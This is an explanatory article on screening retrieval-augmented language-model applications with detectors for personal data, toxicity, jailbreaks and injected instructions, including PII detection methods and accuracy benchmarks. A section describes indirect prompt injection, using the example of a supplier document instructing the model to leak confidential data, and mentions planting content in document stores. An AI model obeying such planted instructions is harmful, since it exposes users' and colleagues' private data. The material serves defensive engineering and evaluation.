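# Safety screening of retrieval-augmented language-model applications: detecting personal data leaks, toxic content and jailbreak attempts

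## How a retrieval-augmented application works and where it is checked

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a design for applications built on large language models. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model with the question. The model can then answer from text that was never in its training data, such as a company's internal rules or a page edited this morning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, credit the design with more factual answers, easier updating and the possibility of tracing an answer back to its source. However, an outsider who cannot alter the model or the user's message may still change the answer by changing a document. The documents also often contain information that not every user should read.

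Developers place detectors around the model. A detector is any program that reads a text and returns a score or label for one unwanted property, such as a phone number or abusive language. Some detectors are little more than lists of patterns. Others are guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to judge whether a text breaks a written safety policy. Both kinds leave the application's model unchanged, and ordinary software determines what happens after a detector returns its result.

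### From a stored document to an answer

Suppose an employee asks a company assistant how many weeks of parental leave she can have. Before she types anything, software has already extracted the text of handbooks, memos and wiki pages, split it into chunks of perhaps a few paragraphs, and computed an embedding for each chunk. An embedding is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores the chunks and their embeddings in an index.

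When a user asks a question, the application computes an embedding of it and looks for the chunks with the closest embeddings, commonly measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Another program may reorder these candidates, and the few that are kept are the retrieved passages. The application then combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the passages, the conversation so far and the new question into a single input, and the model generates an answer from it.

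NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrates such an input with a financial assistant. The system prompt asks for helpful, concise replies. The user has already asked for one company's net income in a certain quarter and now asks for "their operating cash flow". The input also includes two retrieved documents with quarterly results, and the model receives everything as one run of text. NIST traces many security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the problem to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. In the leave example, the developer's rule "do not discuss individual employees" and a sentence from a memo sit in the same input. Training may lead the model to give the rule more weight, but the input format does not enforce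 it.

### Four places for a detector

Xu and colleagues divide the path that text takes through a retrieval-augmented application into six stages: raw sources, indexing, retrieval, assembly of the input, generation and the delivered response. A detector can read the text at four points: when documents enter the store, when a question comes in, after the search selects passages, and after the model produces an answer.

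A check at storage time can examine the whole document while no user is waiting, so the detector can be slow and thorough. However, it cannot take into account who will later ask for the document, or why. For example, a memo with the home address of an employee on leave is routine material for the personnel department but a leak if almost anyone else receives it. Little research covers checks at this stage. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 begin by planting content in the document store, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers make their main intervention there. These counts do not measure how often such attacks happen in practice. According to the survey, planted texts are also increasingly fluent and on topic, which is a concern because many defences at later stages look for passages that stand out.

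The question check reads the user's message before the search runs. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) treats moderation and personal-data detection at this point as core parts of the first stage of a deployment, since malicious requests and personal data from users both create risks for later systems. Stopping a bad request here also saves the computation needed to answer it. But the detector has no access to the documents, so it cannot tell whether answering "Who approved the last exception to the leave policy?" would reveal only the name of a department or a colleague's name and illness. Follow-up questions are also hard to check if the detector receives only the latest message. In the financial example above, it could not tell whose cash flow "their" refers to.

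Between the search and the model, a passage check can examine the outside text about to enter the model's input and compare it with the question. This is the last opportunity to remove a hostile instruction before the model processes it. Speed is important because the check has to run on several passages for every question. On a single data-centre graphics processor, Minko and colleagues measured 0.019 seconds per request for the fastest version of their small detector, and 0.051 and 0.744 seconds for two guard models roughly fifty times its size. The check is also limited by how the document was split. A chunk may contain a phone number while the matching name is in the next chunk, which the search did not retrieve.

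Only the answer check has the text that the user would receive, so it can catch a leaked address whatever caused the leak. The answer alone, however, does not show whether the address came from a passage, the user's own message or the model's invention. Developers may therefore supply the question and passages too, but this extra text can change a guard model's verdict. Many assistants display their answers word by word, so a detector that waits for the last word either delays the display or acts after the user has read part of the text. If the application turns model output into commands, a practice that NIST lists among the sources of attacks, the check has to come before the command runs.

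Detectors at all four points can miss one kind of misuse because each typically judges a single text or exchange. A user can ask many innocuous questions and piece together a good part of a confidential collection from the replies. Xu and colleagues argue that defending against such attacks requires examining many queries together. They found 31 papers on attacks meant to work across unknown future questions or records, and 2 on defences against them.

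### What the checks look for

Screening looks for personal data, toxic or otherwise harmful content, jailbreaks and injected instructions. Personal-data detectors search for identifiers (often abbreviated PII) that point to a particular person, such as a name, phone number or account number. They usually return a span, which is the exact stretch of text with its start, end and category. Toxicity detectors look for abusive, hateful or threatening language, as defined by a given set of labels, and typically return a label for the whole message. According to Minko and colleagues, production systems often run these two checks as separate subsystems, although their own model does both in one pass.

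Two widely used lists cover most of these risks. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) names twelve, including data privacy, "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" and information security, which covers prompt injection. It warns that how sensitive information is depends heavily on context, and that a model may correctly infer private facts by combining scattered sources. Searching a single passage for identifiers would miss such facts.

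The other list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2026) drew on hundreds of security experts and thousands of real incidents to compile its current ten risks for language-model applications. Prompt injection comes first and sensitive information disclosure second. Toxic content is not a separate entry among the ten risks named in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The list focuses on security and includes harmful output as one possible result of an injection.

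The evidence for ranking prompt injection first is weaker than the evidence for ranking sensitive information disclosure second. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left prompt injection out of the top ten. The list's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so few clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but a shortage of incidents cannot confirm it, and the first place rests mainly on practitioners' judgement. For sensitive information disclosure, practitioners' judgement and the incident record agree closely.

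Many products also check whether the retrieved passages support the answer. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025) presents IBM guard models that test whether the passage is relevant to the question, whether it supports the answer and whether the answer addresses the question. The models also check for harms such as violence, profanity and jailbreaking. The three tests address risks that NIST lists as confabulation and OWASP lists as misinformation. An answer can pass all three and still disclose a colleague's address, so these tests do not replace the other checks.

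### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

A jailbreak is user input meant to make a model produce what its rules forbid. An injected instruction, also called indirect prompt injection, is a command that a third party has placed in a document and that the model may follow as if it came from the user. An employee who words her message to make the assistant reveal why a colleague is on leave is attempting a jailbreak. If she asks an ordinary question about leave, and a passage from an outside supplier's file contains an instruction to include confidential data in the reply, she has done nothing wrong and may be the one harmed.

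The difference determines where a detector can help and what it has to detect. A check on the user's question can catch the jailbreak, but not hostile text that first appears in the store or among the retrieved passages. To catch that text, a detector has to distinguish commands to the model from legitimate commands to the reader, which are common in documents such as a leave policy ("send the completed form to your manager").

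Sources disagree on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user that aims to get around restrictions on output, and reserves the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks by people who modify outside sources. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the software developer Willison wrote that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy misclassified jailbreaking as prompt injection. The distinction matters in practice because a detector's good score for "prompt injection" may come entirely from tests on users' messages, which give little information about how it would do on retrieved documents.

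### What follows a detection

When a detector flags text, the application can block the exchange and show a refusal. It can also mask the flagged span, for instance by replacing the digits with "[phone number]", and let the rest through. Other options are to drop a suspicious passage and let the model answer from the remaining ones, deliver the answer with a warning, or hold the text for a person to review. The choice depends partly on what the detector returns. Masking requires a span, so it isn't possible when the detector only labels a whole message "toxic". Human review suits documents being added to the store far better than user questions, because users expect a reply within seconds.

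A detector's mistake also has different effects depending on the action taken. The user can see a needless block, but if the application silently drops the one passage about adoptive parents, the employee may get a fluent but incomplete answer with no sign that anything is missing. Minko and colleagues describe another option, a cascade, in which a fast detector handles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a slower, stronger model.

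### Measuring a detector's errors

Most detectors produce a score, often between 0 and 1. A guard model that answers "yes" or "no" to the question whether a text is harmful can supply one too, because a language model assigns a raw value to every word it might produce next. If those values are *z*(yes) and *z*(no), the usual score is

score = e^*z*(yes) / (e^*z*(yes) + e^*z*(no)).

Padhi and colleagues refine this by first pooling the values of several variants of each word. The developer then sets a threshold score above which the output counts as a detection.

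Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold checks 1,000 texts, of which 50 are bad. It catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 19 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad texts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless texts | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad texts that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are bad, here 40 of 59, or 68%. So even with a false-positive rate of 2%, almost a third of all alarms are false, and that share would rise if bad texts were rarer. Accuracy, the share of all texts that the detector classifies correctly, is 97%, compared with 95% for a program that never flags anything.

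A detector's recall and false-positive rate together make up its operating point, and moving the threshold changes both. With a lower threshold, the same detector might catch 45 of the bad texts but raise 60 false alarms, giving a recall of 90%, a false-positive rate of about 6% and a precision of 43%.

Papers often report F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). F1 is 73% for the table above. It weights precision and recall equally, regardless of how harmful a miss or a false alarm is in a given application, and it excludes the 931 harmless texts that passed correctly. For personal identifiers, F1 also depends on what counts as a match. Minko and colleagues accept a span only if its start, end and category all match the reference, so if a detector marks a street and house number but omits the town, the result counts as one miss and one false alarm.

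Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A model's AUC and F1 can differ widely. In the comparison by Padhi and colleagues, an early version of Meta's guard model Llama Guard had an AUC of 0.955 but an F1 of only 0.596 on ToxicChat, a test set of users' messages to a chatbot. The model ranked the messages well, but F1 also depends on the threshold and on how many of the messages are toxic.

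## How software finds personal identifiers in text

Software can identify personal data by the form of a string, the words around it, or both. Form is nearly enough for an email address, but a sixteen-digit number in a retrieved passage could be a payment card number, an order number or a printer's serial number, and form is almost useless for a surname like Baker. Developers use four main methods: handwritten patterns, models that label every token, models that take category names as input, and general language models that follow a prompt.

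### Patterns, checksums and nearby words

A regular expression is a pattern that specifies which characters a string may contain and in what order. The pattern for a US zip code is five digits, optionally followed by a hyphen and four more, but a salary or an invoice number can also match it. Presidio, an open-source framework originally developed by Microsoft, therefore gives every match a score. In Microsoft's tutorial page *Example 6*, a zip-code match starts at 0.01. If "zip" or "zipcode" appears nearby, Presidio adds 0.35 and raises any result below 0.4 to 0.4, so the number in "My zip code is 90210" scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.45, it scores 0.46.

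The context word can also come from outside the text. If a table has a column headed "zip", a program can pass the heading along with each cell, and "My code is 90210" then scores 0.4 as well. This matters for a document store because splitting a table into chunks may separate the numbers from their headings.

Some numbers carry a check digit, which a program can test by arithmetic. The test for payment cards is the Luhn check. PCI SSC's *How can I validate if a number is a legitimate credit card* (2012), an answer from the card industry's standards body, gives the steps. Starting from the right, double every second digit, subtract 9 from any result above 9, and add up all the digits, doubled or not. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10. (PCI SSC's wording is "greater than 10", but the double of 5 is exactly 10 and needs the subtraction too.)

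In 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubling falls on the 4 and on seven of the 1s. The other eight 1s stay as they are:

8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30.

The number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail. The last digit is never doubled, so it adds between 0 and 9 to the total, and exactly one of those values makes the total a multiple of 10. One in ten random digit strings therefore also passes. A company with a million sixteen-digit order numbers could expect about 100,000 of them to pass. Nightfall AI's *Why a Credit Card Number Was Not Detected*, a vendor's help page, gives this rate as the reason for also checking the opening digits and the length. Even a number that passes all these checks may not belong to a card, because the formula cannot show whether a bank ever issued it, as PCI SSC notes.

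Vendors differ on whether a detector requires a word like "card" near a card number. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers one card detector that requires a keyword and another for numbers without one nearby. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a detector in its Purview compliance service that ignores numbers banks reserve for testing. A common test number is 4111 1111 1111 1111, so a detector with this exemption is working correctly if it doesn't flag that number.

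Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists how Presidio detects each kind of identifier. It detects UK health service numbers using a pattern, a checksum and context words in the surrounding text. US Social Security numbers have no checksum, so Presidio relies on the nine-digit pattern and the context. For payment cards, it uses only the pattern and checksum. By default, a card number that passes the checksum gets the highest possible score regardless of the surrounding words, so Presidio flags the number in "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111".

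No pattern describes people's names, so Presidio, which is mostly rule-based, uses a separate learned language-processing model to find names and places. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference*, the software runs all its recognizers over the text, raises scores where it finds context words, removes duplicates, drops matches below the threshold and then removes anything on the developer's list of allowed terms. The default threshold is 0, so unless the developer raises it, Presidio returns even the zip-code match with a score of 0.01.

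Minko and colleagues rate rule-based systems as highly precise for structured identifiers but weaker for names and free-form addresses. Their own pipeline therefore uses rules to find phone, card and tax numbers, and a model mainly to find names and addresses. The model often returns the city, street and flat number separately, so another program joins them into one address before it is masked.

### A label for every token

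In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free model that labels every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It has eight categories: private persons, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four boundary tags, which show whether a token begins, continues or ends an identifier, or is the whole identifier. One more label, "outside", marks tokens that are not part of any identifier. The model therefore computes 33 scores (8 × 4 + 1) for each token, one per label.

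If every word were one token, the correct labels for "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." would be begin-person, end-person, outside, outside, begin-address, inside-address and end-address. The begin and end labels let software separate adjacent names. If each token in a name were labeled only "person", the software would read a list of names without commas as one long name.

To build Privacy Filter, OpenAI first trained a generative language model, similar in design to its larger gpt-oss models, to predict the next token. It then replaced the output layer, which scored every word in the vocabulary, with one that scores the 33 labels, and trained the result on labelled text. OpenAI also changed the model to use the text on both sides of each token. A generative model can use only the text before a token, so it could not use the clue that follows the number in "442 222 47571 is my home landline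 number".

In each of the model's eight layers, a token can draw only on itself and the 128 tokens on either side. This window of 257 tokens is shorter than many retrieved passages, though information can in principle travel further over several layers. OpenAI tested this with texts in which a speaker announces that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. The model missed more of these numbers as the distance grew, and OpenAI suspects that the training data had too few such cases. The model accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but a clue thousands of tokens away from a number may not help the model identify it.

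### From token scores to whole spans

The simplest way to use the scores would be to take the best label for each token separately. The following invented scores for "Ben Morgan" show how that can go wrong:

| Label | Ben | Morgan |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token person | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Begin-person | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| End-person | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Outside | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The best label for "Ben" is single-token person, and the best label for "Morgan" is end-person. These labels are incompatible because end-person closes a span that never opened. A program that kept only complete spans would mask "Ben" and leave "Morgan" in the text.

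Privacy Filter compares whole sequences of labels instead. Let *s*ₜ(*y*ₜ) be the score of label *y*ₜ for token *t*, and let *b*(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ) be a value for moving from one label to the next. The score of a whole path is then

score(*y*) = Σ *s*ₜ(*y*ₜ) + Σ *b*(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ),

plus terms for how the path starts and ends. The decoder rules out impossible moves, such as single-token person followed by end-person. With all other moves set to 0, begin-person followed by end-person scores 2.4 + 3.0 = 5.4. Two separate one-word names score 2.6 + 1.2 = 3.8, and "Ben" alone scores 2.6 + 0.8 = 3.4. The full name wins although begin-person was only the second-best label for "Ben".

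Even the seven-word sentence about Ben Morgan has about 43 billion possible label sequences. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without listing them all. At each token, it keeps only the best sequence ending in each of the 33 labels, then extends those 33 sequences to the next token. This takes about 6,500 comparisons for this sentence. This decoding step is separate from the model. For example, a service at UC San Diego returns only the table of 33 scores per token, so users have to do the decoding themselves.

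Developers can adjust the result by changing the values that control moves between labels. Software Mansion's *Interface*, part of a third-party software library's documentation, lists six such values, which apply to staying outside a span, entering one, continuing it, closing it, returning to the background after it, and starting a new span directly after another. A positive value makes a move more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

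Suppose, again with invented scores, that "Jordan" in "ask Jordan for the form" gets 2.0 for outside and 1.4 for single-token person. With all six values at 0, the decoder leaves the name unmarked. If the developer adds 1.0 for entering a span, the total for person rises to 2.4 and the decoder marks the name. But the bonus applies to every word. If "Jordan" in "our office in Jordan" gets 2.2 for outside and 1.5 for person, the bonus raises person to 2.5 and the decoder wrongly marks the country. As with a lower threshold, recall goes up and precision goes down.

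These values take the place of a threshold, because the decoder returns spans without scores. The lack of scores makes it harder to compare Privacy Filter with other detectors at the same false-positive rate. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in the Cisco paper *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, therefore computed the probability of each category at each token, over all possible paths, and used the highest value in the text as the score.

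### What Privacy Filter is likely to get wrong

OpenAI expects the model to make errors on several kinds of text. It may miss uncommon names, initials, names that follow regional customs, and passwords in unfamiliar formats. It may mask public figures, places or ordinary nouns when the context is ambiguous, and it may mistake harmless random-looking strings for passwords. Accuracy may also drop in languages other than English and in non-Latin scripts.

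Layout can also cause errors. In one of OpenAI's tests, line breaks split a web address into pieces, and the model labelled two of the pieces as people's names. Text extracted from PDFs and slides often has stray line breaks, so this kind of error is likely in applications that retrieve such files.

The model may apply its categories loosely. In the sample email about a product launch in OpenAI's announcement, it masks the launch date as a private date and the project file number as an account number. OpenAI defines a private date as one that identifies a private person, which a launch date does not do. If the application screened project documents this way, its users could no longer find out from it when the product comes out. OpenAI describes the model as a redaction aid that does not guarantee anonymity or legal compliance, and recommends human review for medical, legal, financial and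 personnel records.

### Category names as input

Privacy Filter puts passport numbers and bank accounts in the same category, so a developer who wants to treat them differently has to retrain the model. The GLiNER family of models avoids this by taking the categories as part of the input. In an example from *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026), a program gives the model the text "Email john.smith@acme.com or call +1 415 555 0199", the category names "email", "phone_number" and "person", and a threshold of 0.5. The model scores how well each candidate span matches each category name and returns the spans that score above the threshold, with their positions, categories and scores. The developer can add a short description to each category name and can change the list without changing the model.

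Zaratiana and colleagues trained their version on 42 types of identifier, which may overlap. For example, a full name can contain a first name and a last name, and a web address can contain an access token. An application can mask the whole address or only the access token. Privacy Filter cannot label overlapping identifiers because its decoder assigns exactly one label to each token of text.

This flexibility requires more computing time. The usual GLiNER model processes the category names together with the text, so that each can influence how the model represents the other. It must repeat this work for every request, and long descriptions make it slower. Minko and colleagues also built a version that processes the names and text separately, then compares the results. An application with a fixed list of categories can then process the names once and store the results, but the names and text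 no longer influence each other's representations.

A GLiNER model will accept "badge number" as a category even if its training did not prepare it to recognise one. Hsu and Berlin used only the category names that each GLiNER model's makers documented as supported, and they note that flexible models still depend on the data and definitions used to train them. A developer who adds a category therefore has to test it on real examples before relying on it.

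### Prompting a general language model

A general language model can also find personal identifiers by following written instructions. Hsu and Berlin used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini this way to prepare training data. They gave the model a text and detailed definitions of several categories, and it returned the categories present, the exact identifiers and a reason for each decision. Developers can change a category by editing a paragraph of the instructions, and they can add conditions that are hard to express in a category name, such as "phone numbers, except those of company departments".

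Software still needs the position of each identifier in the text. When OpenAI used a GPT-5 model to label some of the training data for Privacy Filter, it asked for the answer in two formats, a list with character positions and a copy of the text with tags around the identifiers. A language model can miscount characters in the first format and alter words in the second, so a program should compare every returned span with the original text before masking anything.

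The main drawback of using a general model is cost. Minko and colleagues compare their detectors with Llama-3-70B, a general model with nearly five hundred times as many parameters as their smallest detector, and say such models cost substantially more to run. A general model also writes its answer token by token, so it takes longer on a passage with thirty identifiers than on a passage with one. However, the paper's timings for large guard models come from moderation requests, so developers can't use them to estimate how long listing identifiers would take.

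Using a model hosted by another company also weakens privacy, because that company receives every text with its identifiers still in it. OpenAI gives this as a reason for making Privacy Filter small enough to run on a laptop. A blog note, *Privacy filter* (2026), puts the download at about 2.8 GB.

### Speed, memory and changing the categories

Hsu and Berlin compared the specialised models on 600 inputs from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using one graphics processor. The inputs were an equal mix of short, medium and long texts.

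| Detector | Peak memory (GiB) | Median time per input (milliseconds) | Inputs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's detector | 0.33 | 19.9 | 59.65 |
| GLiNER2-PII | 5.77 | 26.6 | 30.78 |
| NVIDIA's GLiNER model | 11.03 | 76.5 | 13.43 |
| Privacy Filter | 6.25 | 173.9 | 6.05 |

At these speeds, checking five retrieved passages one after another would take about 0.1 seconds with Cisco's detector and almost 0.9 seconds with Privacy Filter. A user would notice the second delay. However, the figures come from the makers of the fastest detector, with no independent measurements alongside them. It is also a little surprising that Privacy Filter is the slowest, because it uses only 50 million of its roughly 1.5 billion parameters for any one token, fewer than Cisco's model has in total. The timings cover everything from splitting the text into tokens to decoding the spans, so they do not show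 which step is slow. The gap may well differ on another processor or with shorter texts.

A developer can add a pattern in a few lines of code and run it without a graphics processor, but someone has to write each pattern and choose its context words in every language the documents use. Privacy Filter and Cisco's detector need new training when the categories change. Cisco's training run took only about 25 minutes on four graphics processors, but preparing the labelled examples takes far more work. With GLiNER models and prompted language models, a developer can try a new category within minutes, but checking each text is slower or more expensive.

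Hsu and Berlin propose their small model as the first stage of a cascade that passes every flagged text to slower checks. This saves time if few texts contain identifiers. In a personnel archive, where nearly every page has a name or a number, most of the text would still go to the slower checks.

### Where the training labels come from

A model that labels tokens learns from texts in which the identifiers are already marked. Real documents full of personal data are hard to share, so developers often invent documents instead. Zaratiana and colleagues had a large language model write 4,910 texts in seven languages, including invoices, medical records and support tickets, and mark the identifiers as it wrote. For each text, their software varied the instructions about which identifiers to include or leave out, what kind of document to write, and what tone to use. No human annotators checked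 the results.

OpenAI combined public and synthetic data. To make the synthetic examples, it took identifiers from public datasets, varied their format and placed them in natural sentences. Software then discarded examples that lacked the intended identifier or contained an unintended one. Where public data lacked labels, OpenAI used both answer formats described above, each at two levels of reasoning effort.

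Hsu and Berlin started from a different problem. The many public datasets disagree about what counts as an identifier. One large dataset, AI4Privacy, marks the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. A model trained on many such examples learns to guess a code's category from its format. If another dataset leaves similar codes unmarked, a model trained on both gets contradictory examples.

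The two researchers therefore defined twelve categories, all structured identifiers such as card, passport and phone numbers; names and street addresses are not included. Each definition covers what belongs in the category, how much evidence the text must provide, where the span starts and ends, and how to handle difficult cases. For payment cards, the last four digits count if the text identifies them as part of a card number, but the security code does not. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111 does not count as a card number in a sentence about an order number. The number 1234-5678-9012-3456 does count if the text presents it as a card, even though it fails the Luhn check.

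Presidio's standard card recognizer gives the opposite result for both of the last two examples because it relies on the checksum rather than the words. An application that must not store usable card numbers loses little by ignoring 1234-5678-9012-3456. But if a customer mistypes one digit of a real card number, the checksum fails and fifteen correct digits stay in the text.

GPT-5 Mini then used the twelve definitions to label about 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets, replacing any existing labels. The collection includes ordinary chatbot conversations and jailbreak prompts so the detector also learns from text with few or no identifiers. Hsu and Berlin inspected samples and revised the definitions when they found repeated mistakes.

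Hsu and Berlin also relabelled two test datasets, which shows how much the definitions change. For five categories in AI4Privacy, including passport and tax numbers, 59% to 86% of the examples that either set of labels marked positive were positive only under the original labels. They asked two newer language models to judge a sample of these disagreements, and the models agreed with the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases. So the relabelling removed many doubtful examples, but perhaps some good ones too. One rejected number had the format of a Swiss social security number, which a Swiss reader might recognise without explanation.

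The other dataset, NVIDIA's Nemotron-PII, labeled web addresses but not the numerical internet addresses (IP addresses) inside them. The new definitions include these IP addresses, and both judges almost always agreed. NVIDIA's own GLiNER model, which was trained on this dataset, missed many of them. Hsu and Berlin plausibly attribute this to the missing labels.

Cisco's detector has two classifiers on top of one small language model. One estimates which categories occur anywhere in the text. The other scores every token for each of the twelve categories, and neighbouring tokens above a threshold form a span. The detector keeps a span only if the whole-text classifier has also detected its category. For example, the token classifier may mark a parcel number in a support ticket because it looks like a tax number, but the detector can discard that span if nothing else in the ticket suggests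 tax. This check allowed Hsu and Berlin to set a lower token threshold and recover more of each genuine identifier. They also report that training the two classifiers together improved span recall compared with training the token classifier alone. Both classifiers run in a single pass, so the check adds little time.

Whether a business phone number counts as personal also depends on the definition. OpenAI's category covers phone numbers associated with a private person, so Privacy Filter tends not to flag a company's switchboard number. Cisco's definition covers any number that the context identifies as a phone number. In the earlier example of the company assistant, Cisco's detector would flag the personnel department's helpline in the leave policy, and an application that masked every detection would hide the number the employee needs.

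Hsu and Berlin defend the broad definition by arguing that an application can discard unwanted detections but cannot recover identifiers that a narrower model did not mark. The argument works well for a helpline number, which a developer can add to a list of allowed numbers. It is weaker for a supplier's mobile number in an old email, because the detector outputs only the number and the label "phone", and a later program or person still has to work out whether the number belongs to a business or a private individual.

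Other datasets use different criteria for which identifiers to label. SPY, a collection of synthetic legal and medical questions, labels only those of the person asking. A model trained on those labels would learn to mask the patient's phone number but leave her sister's in the text. OpenAI has trained an internal version of Privacy Filter that distinguishes private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence.

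## How accurate the identifier detectors are

Published scores for the same identifier detector can differ greatly. OpenAI's Privacy Filter has an F1 (the measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.960 in OpenAI's main test and 0.171 in one outside test. Much of the gap comes from differences in the tests' texts, lists of identifiers and rules for what counts as a correct detection.

### Exact and partial matches

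The sentence "Send the badge to Aisha Rahman at 40 Mill Lane" contains a name and an address. Suppose a detector marks "Aisha" as a name and "40 Mill Lane" as an address.

Suppose a text contains the name "Aisha Rahman" and a three-word address, and a detector marks the full address but only "Aisha" from the name. Exact-match scoring requires the right category, start and end, so the address counts as correct, "Aisha" as a false alarm and "Aisha Rahman" as a miss. Partial-match scoring requires only some overlap between two spans of the same category, so both detections are correct. A tester can also score each token separately. If every word is one token, the detector has marked four of the five identifier words, and no others.

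| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Partial match | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Token by token | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 0.89 |

Neither span rule measures the harm very well. The partial-match score is perfect even though the surname stays in the text. The exact-match score would still have been 0.50 if the detector had marked "to Aisha Rahman", even though that would have hidden the whole name and only one harmless word.

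Other tests measure only whether a detector can tell that a text contains an identifier of a given category. The tester runs the detector on many ordinary texts and finds the lowest threshold at which it wrongly flags no more than a fixed share of them, such as 0.1%, then measures recall at that threshold on texts with known identifiers. This allows a fair comparison between detectors that flag rarely and those that flag often. But it doesn't test whether a detector finds where an identifier starts and ends. The sentence above would count as a hit for "name" even if "Aisha" alone scored above the threshold.

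### OpenAI's own test

OpenAI's model scored an F1 of 0.960 on PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of invented texts published by AI4Privacy. OpenAI used about 47,700 examples in six European languages from the test split and did not train the model on the rest of the collection. Counted by tokens, precision was 0.940 and recall was 0.980. Counted by spans, F1 was 0.926. The gap between token and span scores was much larger for passwords and keys in program code (0.842 and 0.617), because the model often found only part of a secret or included too much.

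OpenAI also published a corrected score for PII-Masking-300k, 0.974 by tokens and 0.942 by spans. The company had noticed that many apparent false alarms were real identifiers that the dataset's labels had missed. It used GPT-5.4 to review these detections, and the model classified about 10,000 of them as missing labels. After human reviewers checked 100 of the decisions and agreed with all of them, OpenAI stopped counting those detections as errors.

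This correction is reasonable, but it can only raise the score. OpenAI tried the same review on labelled identifiers that Privacy Filter had missed, found that GPT-5.4 agreed with human reviewers only 85% of the time, and left those labels unchanged. Identifiers that both the labels and the model missed were not counted. The uncorrected score of 0.960 was itself measured after OpenAI had used automatic rules to remove some doubtful labels from the published set.

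### Why outside tests give lower scores

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model on 32 datasets in 14 languages without further training, using up to 2,000 texts from most datasets and exact-match scoring. The English results for personal data also cover three general-purpose alternatives and Presidio, a mostly rule-based framework, in its default configuration.

| Texts | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o | XLM-RoBERTa |
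|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 | 0.269 |
| Nemotron-PII | 0.559 | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.478 | 0.127 |
| Customer support | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 | – |
| Finance | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 | 0.152 |
| Medical questions (SPY) | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 | 0.111 |
| Legal questions (SPY) | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.587 | 0.156 |

XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, scores low on phone and account numbers because the version used here was trained to find people, organisations and places.

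The AI4Privacy texts come from the same collection that OpenAI used, so the like-for-like comparison is between 0.855 and OpenAI's span score of 0.926, not 0.960. OpenAI's cleaning of the labels may explain part of the remaining difference.

Nemotron-PII has more than 55 categories of identifier and Privacy Filter has eight, so many of the dataset's labels have no close counterpart in the model. When Hsu and Berlin tested Privacy Filter on Nemotron-PII for email addresses and phone numbers only, using their own labels, its exact-match F1 was 0.922. The score of 0.559 is therefore a poor measure of how well the model finds the identifiers it was built to find.

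Uppala warns engineers to expect "false-positive rates of 40–55%" outside finance. These figures appear to be one minus precision, not false-positive rates, which these tests did not measure.

Uppala also trained XLM-RoBERTa on labelled examples from the target dataset. It outperformed Privacy Filter, which had no such training, after about 500 examples on AI4Privacy and after 100 on French, German and Spanish customer-support texts. However, Uppala counted any overlap as a match for XLM-RoBERTa but required exact boundaries from Privacy Filter, so XLM-RoBERTa would probably need more examples to outperform it under equal scoring.

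*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 13,427 texts in 25 languages, covering 51 categories, from passport numbers to religion and job titles. It tested five detectors on 1,000 of these texts, 40 per language.

| Detector | F1, partial match | F1, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 |
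| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 |
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 |

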